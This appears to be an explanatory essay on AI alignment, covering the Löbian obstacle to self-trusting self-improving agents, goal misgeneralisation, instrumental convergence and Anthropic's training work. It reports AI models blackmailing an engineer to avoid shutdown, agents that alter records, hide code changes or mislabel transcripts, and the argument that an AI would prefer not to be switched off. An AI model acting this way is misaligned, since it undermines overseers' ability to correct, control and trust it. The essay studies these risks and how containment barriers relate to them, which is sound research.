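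*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent for which this proof ought to be easy. The agent has a clever component, the suggester, that its designers don't fully trust. The suggester proposes an action along with a proof that the action is safe, meaning at least as good as a default such as doing nothing. A simple verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the action, and otherwise it takes the default.

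Suppose the agent considers building a successor with the same design. It would like to reason as follows:

1. The successor departs from the default only when it has a proof that the new action is safe.
2. If the successor's proof system proves that an action is safe, the action is safe.
3. So everything the successor does will be safe.

The agent can establish the first step by reading the successor's code. The second step looks like common sense, but the agent can't prove it if both use the same proof system, unless that system is so flawed that it can prove anything.

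### How Löb's theorem blocks the proof

A proof system is a set of axioms with rules for drawing conclusions from them. One example is ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which covers almost all of mathematics. Löb's theorem (1955) concerns systems that can reason about their own proofs. If such a system can prove "if X is provable in this system, then X is true", it can already prove X. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) concludes from this that a proof system can't establish its own reliability about a statement unless it can already settle that statement.

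Let H be the claim that cutting off a hospital's power is safe. The agent doesn't believe H. It only wants to say that if its system ever proved H, then H would be true. This is enough to produce a proof of H:

1. Write a sentence L that means "if the system proves L, then H is true". Logicians have known how to construct sentences that refer to themselves in this way since the 1930s.
2. If the system proves L, it can also prove that it has proved L, since checking a proof is mechanical. Combining this fact with L gives a proof of H.
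3. The system can carry out the reasoning in step 2 itself. It therefore proves "if the system proves L, then the system proves H".
4. The agent's trust in the system adds "if the system proves H, then H is true". Together with step 3, this gives "if the system proves L, then H is true".
5. But that sentence is L. The system has now proved L, so by step 2 it can prove H.

These steps work for any statement H. An agent that trusted its own system about every statement could therefore prove that 0 equals 1 and that any action is safe. An agent that uses ZFC avoids this, assuming ZFC is consistent, because ZFC doesn't include that trust. But then the agent can't use this argument to approve even an exact copy of itself. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle.

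Human designers don't face the obstacle with the first agent. If they believe that ZFC proves only true statements, they can conclude that an agent acting on ZFC proofs is safe. The agent can't rely on that belief when it has to approve the next agent.

Fallenstein and Soares used a simple story to show why designers shouldn't just tell the agent to trust its successors. An agent wants someone to press a button but doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or find a good argument that a later version will, so the button will get pressed either way and it can wait. The next version reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. They called this the procrastination paradox. An agent that can't trust its successor has to press the button itself, so the Löbian obstacle is useful in this case.

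### What the repairs achieved

A proof system can't prove that everything it proves is true, but a stronger system can prove this about it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff used this to build a sequence of proof systems that starts with ZFC, where each later system adds the axiom that whatever the previous one proves is true. An agent seven levels above ZFC can approve a successor at level six, which can approve one at level five, but after seven rewrites they reach ZFC and have to stop. Starting higher only postpones this, and an agent that is supposed to be improving itself ends up with a weaker proof system after each rewrite.

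Fallenstein and Soares also reported a better solution, an endless series of systems in which each trusts the next about a limited class of statements. These include claims a computer could check one moment at a time, such as "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world". Agents using these systems could keep rewriting themselves forever.

By the time of a later MIRI workshop, researchers had designs that escaped both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox, but they were still dissatisfied. *Vingean Reflection*, a summary of the open problems, illustrates why with an agent that proves a difficult statement, runs out of memory and writes the result in a notebook. When the agent later reads the notebook, it can conclude that it once proved the statement, but for most of the designs Löb's theorem prevents it from concluding that the statement is true. In *Paradoxes of rational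 agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Nik Weaver suggested letting an agent act on a proof that a proof exists as if it had the proof itself. This helps with the notebook problem but doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle.

Later researchers found other partial solutions. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) implemented one of the designs in a working theorem prover, but they had to assume an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals, which are infinities so large that the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) can't prove they exist. *Embedded Agency* (2019) noted that the results up to then covered only limited kinds of decision-maker, such as one that accepts any option above a threshold. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) showed that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and proposed two replacements.

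Real agents mostly reason with probabilities, to which Löb's theorem doesn't apply, as Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, used this to study agents that maximise expected utility. They proved that, under certain assumptions, such an agent has no reason to prefer rewriting itself. The agent knows what rule it will use to make its later choices, but not what those choices will be, as Vingean reflection requires.

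The assumptions are demanding, though. Demski and colleagues compare one of them to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. Another allows each rewrite to change only one of the agent's responses. They described their proofs as sketches and said such theorems had a long way to go before they could offer much practical advice. Demski has since turned to a question closer to the symmetry objection. According to his profile at MATS, a research mentoring programme, he is modelling human progress and AI progress as two idealised reasoners and asking when one should trust the other.

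A more practical version of the idea already works for ordinary programs. *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a system that can rewrite the rules it runs by, but only if each change comes with a machine-checked proof that it adds something new without altering the results of existing programs. The system accepts a change that makes the expression "(2 3 4)", which previously had no meaning, mean two times three times four, and rejects one that would double every numerical result. A language model can propose the changes, since only the checker has to be trustworthy.

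Amin's system shows that people can safely accept changes they didn't foresee if they can state exactly what must stay the same. It is much harder to state what must stay the same for an AI to remain good for people. Even a complete theory of Vingean reflection would show only how each version of an AI could preserve the goal of the one before, and the same methods would preserve a harmful goal just as well. Fallenstein and Soares also thought real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs. Their work is a reasonable answer to the symmetry objection for an AI with a known, written goal, but companies don't build their leading AIs that way.

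### Goals that nobody wrote down

Companies train modern AIs by adjusting them until they behave well on examples. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a robot trained to find a red square in a maze. Once released, it gets hold of some red paint and starts painting the ground, because the goal it learned was red ground. This goal and the intended one lead to the same behaviour in a maze with no paint.

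Even a simple robot could make this mistake, so the difficulty doesn't come from Vingean unpredictability, but intelligence makes it worse. A smarter agent has more options, including some its trainers never imagined, and any of these might, like the paint, separate the goal it learned from the goal they intended. People can't test an AI's preferences among options they can't think of. To that extent, the premise counts against building in the right goals, at least by training.

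If nobody knows an AI's goal, nobody can tell which outcome to expect from the prediction that it will get what it wants. People who expect a bad outcome therefore rely on instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means. Soares and Fallenstein argued that nearly all goals are easier to achieve with more resources, including resources that people now depend on. They added that an agent normally has reason to protect its current goals, because it would stop working towards them if people changed them.

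Even without knowing an AI's exact goal, you might be able to predict with confidence that it would prefer to stay on. Suppose it can reach one outcome if it lets people switch it off and nine others if it doesn't. If its goal is a random ranking of the ten outcomes, its favourite will be among those nine 90% of the time. If there are 999 others instead of nine, the figure is 99.9%.

But trainers reward behaviour they like, which may include stopping when asked, so training doesn't pick goals at random. Nobody knows how far from random the resulting goals are. Seizing resources also requires effort and risks a fight, so a weak agent might do better by trading. These drawbacks would matter less to an agent far stronger than everyone else. The argument for instrumental convergence is therefore most convincing for a superintelligence with an open-ended goal, and much less convincing for a modest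 AI asked to book a flight.

Predicting that an AI will seek money and computers doesn't help people tell a good AI from a bad one, because a Friendly AI would seek them too. If people don't know an AI's goal, they lose the main reason to expect a good outcome but still have a reason to fear conflict. That supports Yudkowsky's warning about hostile AI, but it makes his original recommendation to build in the right goals look riskier.

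### How far good behaviour carries over

Researchers can at least measure whether training on one kind of situation improves behaviour in another. In 2025 Anthropic reported that AI models from several companies sometimes did seriously harmful things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to train this behaviour out of Anthropic's Claude models.

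The obvious method was to train a model on invented temptations similar to those in the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail after this training, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models in situations very different from its training. Kutasov and colleagues got better results by training older models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. The researchers suggested that giving advice taught the models ethical reasoning and not just correct answers.

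The researchers also trained models on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. This cut misbehaviour to less than a third. The results are encouraging because an adviser's situation is very different from that of an AI about to be shut down, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to pass the test.

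A score near zero is weak evidence about rare failures. If a model behaves well in 1,000 independent tests, its true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million similar decisions. No number of similar tests can establish how it will behave in a very different situation. In a summer 2026 follow-up, Anthropic acknowledged substantial progress on the blackmail tests but reported new failures in other simulated settings, where AI agents altered records, hid a change to some code or mislabelled a transcript.

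Training meant to shape an AI's character might change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues found that some kinds of training carried over to new contexts much better than others, but they had to run tests to find out which, and nobody can run such tests on a superintelligence before building one. If researchers could reliably read a model's goals from its internal workings, they would depend much less on these tests.

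### Choosing between two uncertain methods

Suppose there is a probability p that an AI's goals are good enough, and a probability b that the barriers around it will hold if they aren't. The chance of avoiding disaster is then:

P(safe) = p + (1 − p)b

The premise that nobody can foresee a smarter agent's moves is a direct reason to think that b, the chance that a barrier holds, is low for any barrier that depends on foresight. It affects p, the chance that the AI has good goals, only indirectly, through the options that nobody thought to test. So the objection doesn't show that barriers and good goals are equally hopeless. But p could also be low because of how companies train AIs, and a low p does not raise b. If each is 10%, using both gives only a 19% chance of safety, which is a good reason not to build the AI yet.

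Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lean toward this view. They want researchers to take seriously the possibility that nobody can make a generally intelligent AI safe, though they don't claim that alignment is doomed or that people should stop working on it. They also want researchers to work out how governments could identify the most dangerous research and prevent it from spreading. They admit that none of the political options is appealing, since effective limits might require surveillance or restrictions on personal computers.

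If people do build the AI, uncertainty about its goals makes barriers more valuable as a backstop. With a 60% chance of good goals and a 10% chance that the barriers hold, adding the barriers raises the chance of safety from 60% to 64%. Overconfidence in the barriers could erase this small benefit. If the barriers made the designers careless enough to reduce the chance of good goals to 55%, the chance of safety would fall to 59.5%, slightly lower than without the barriers.
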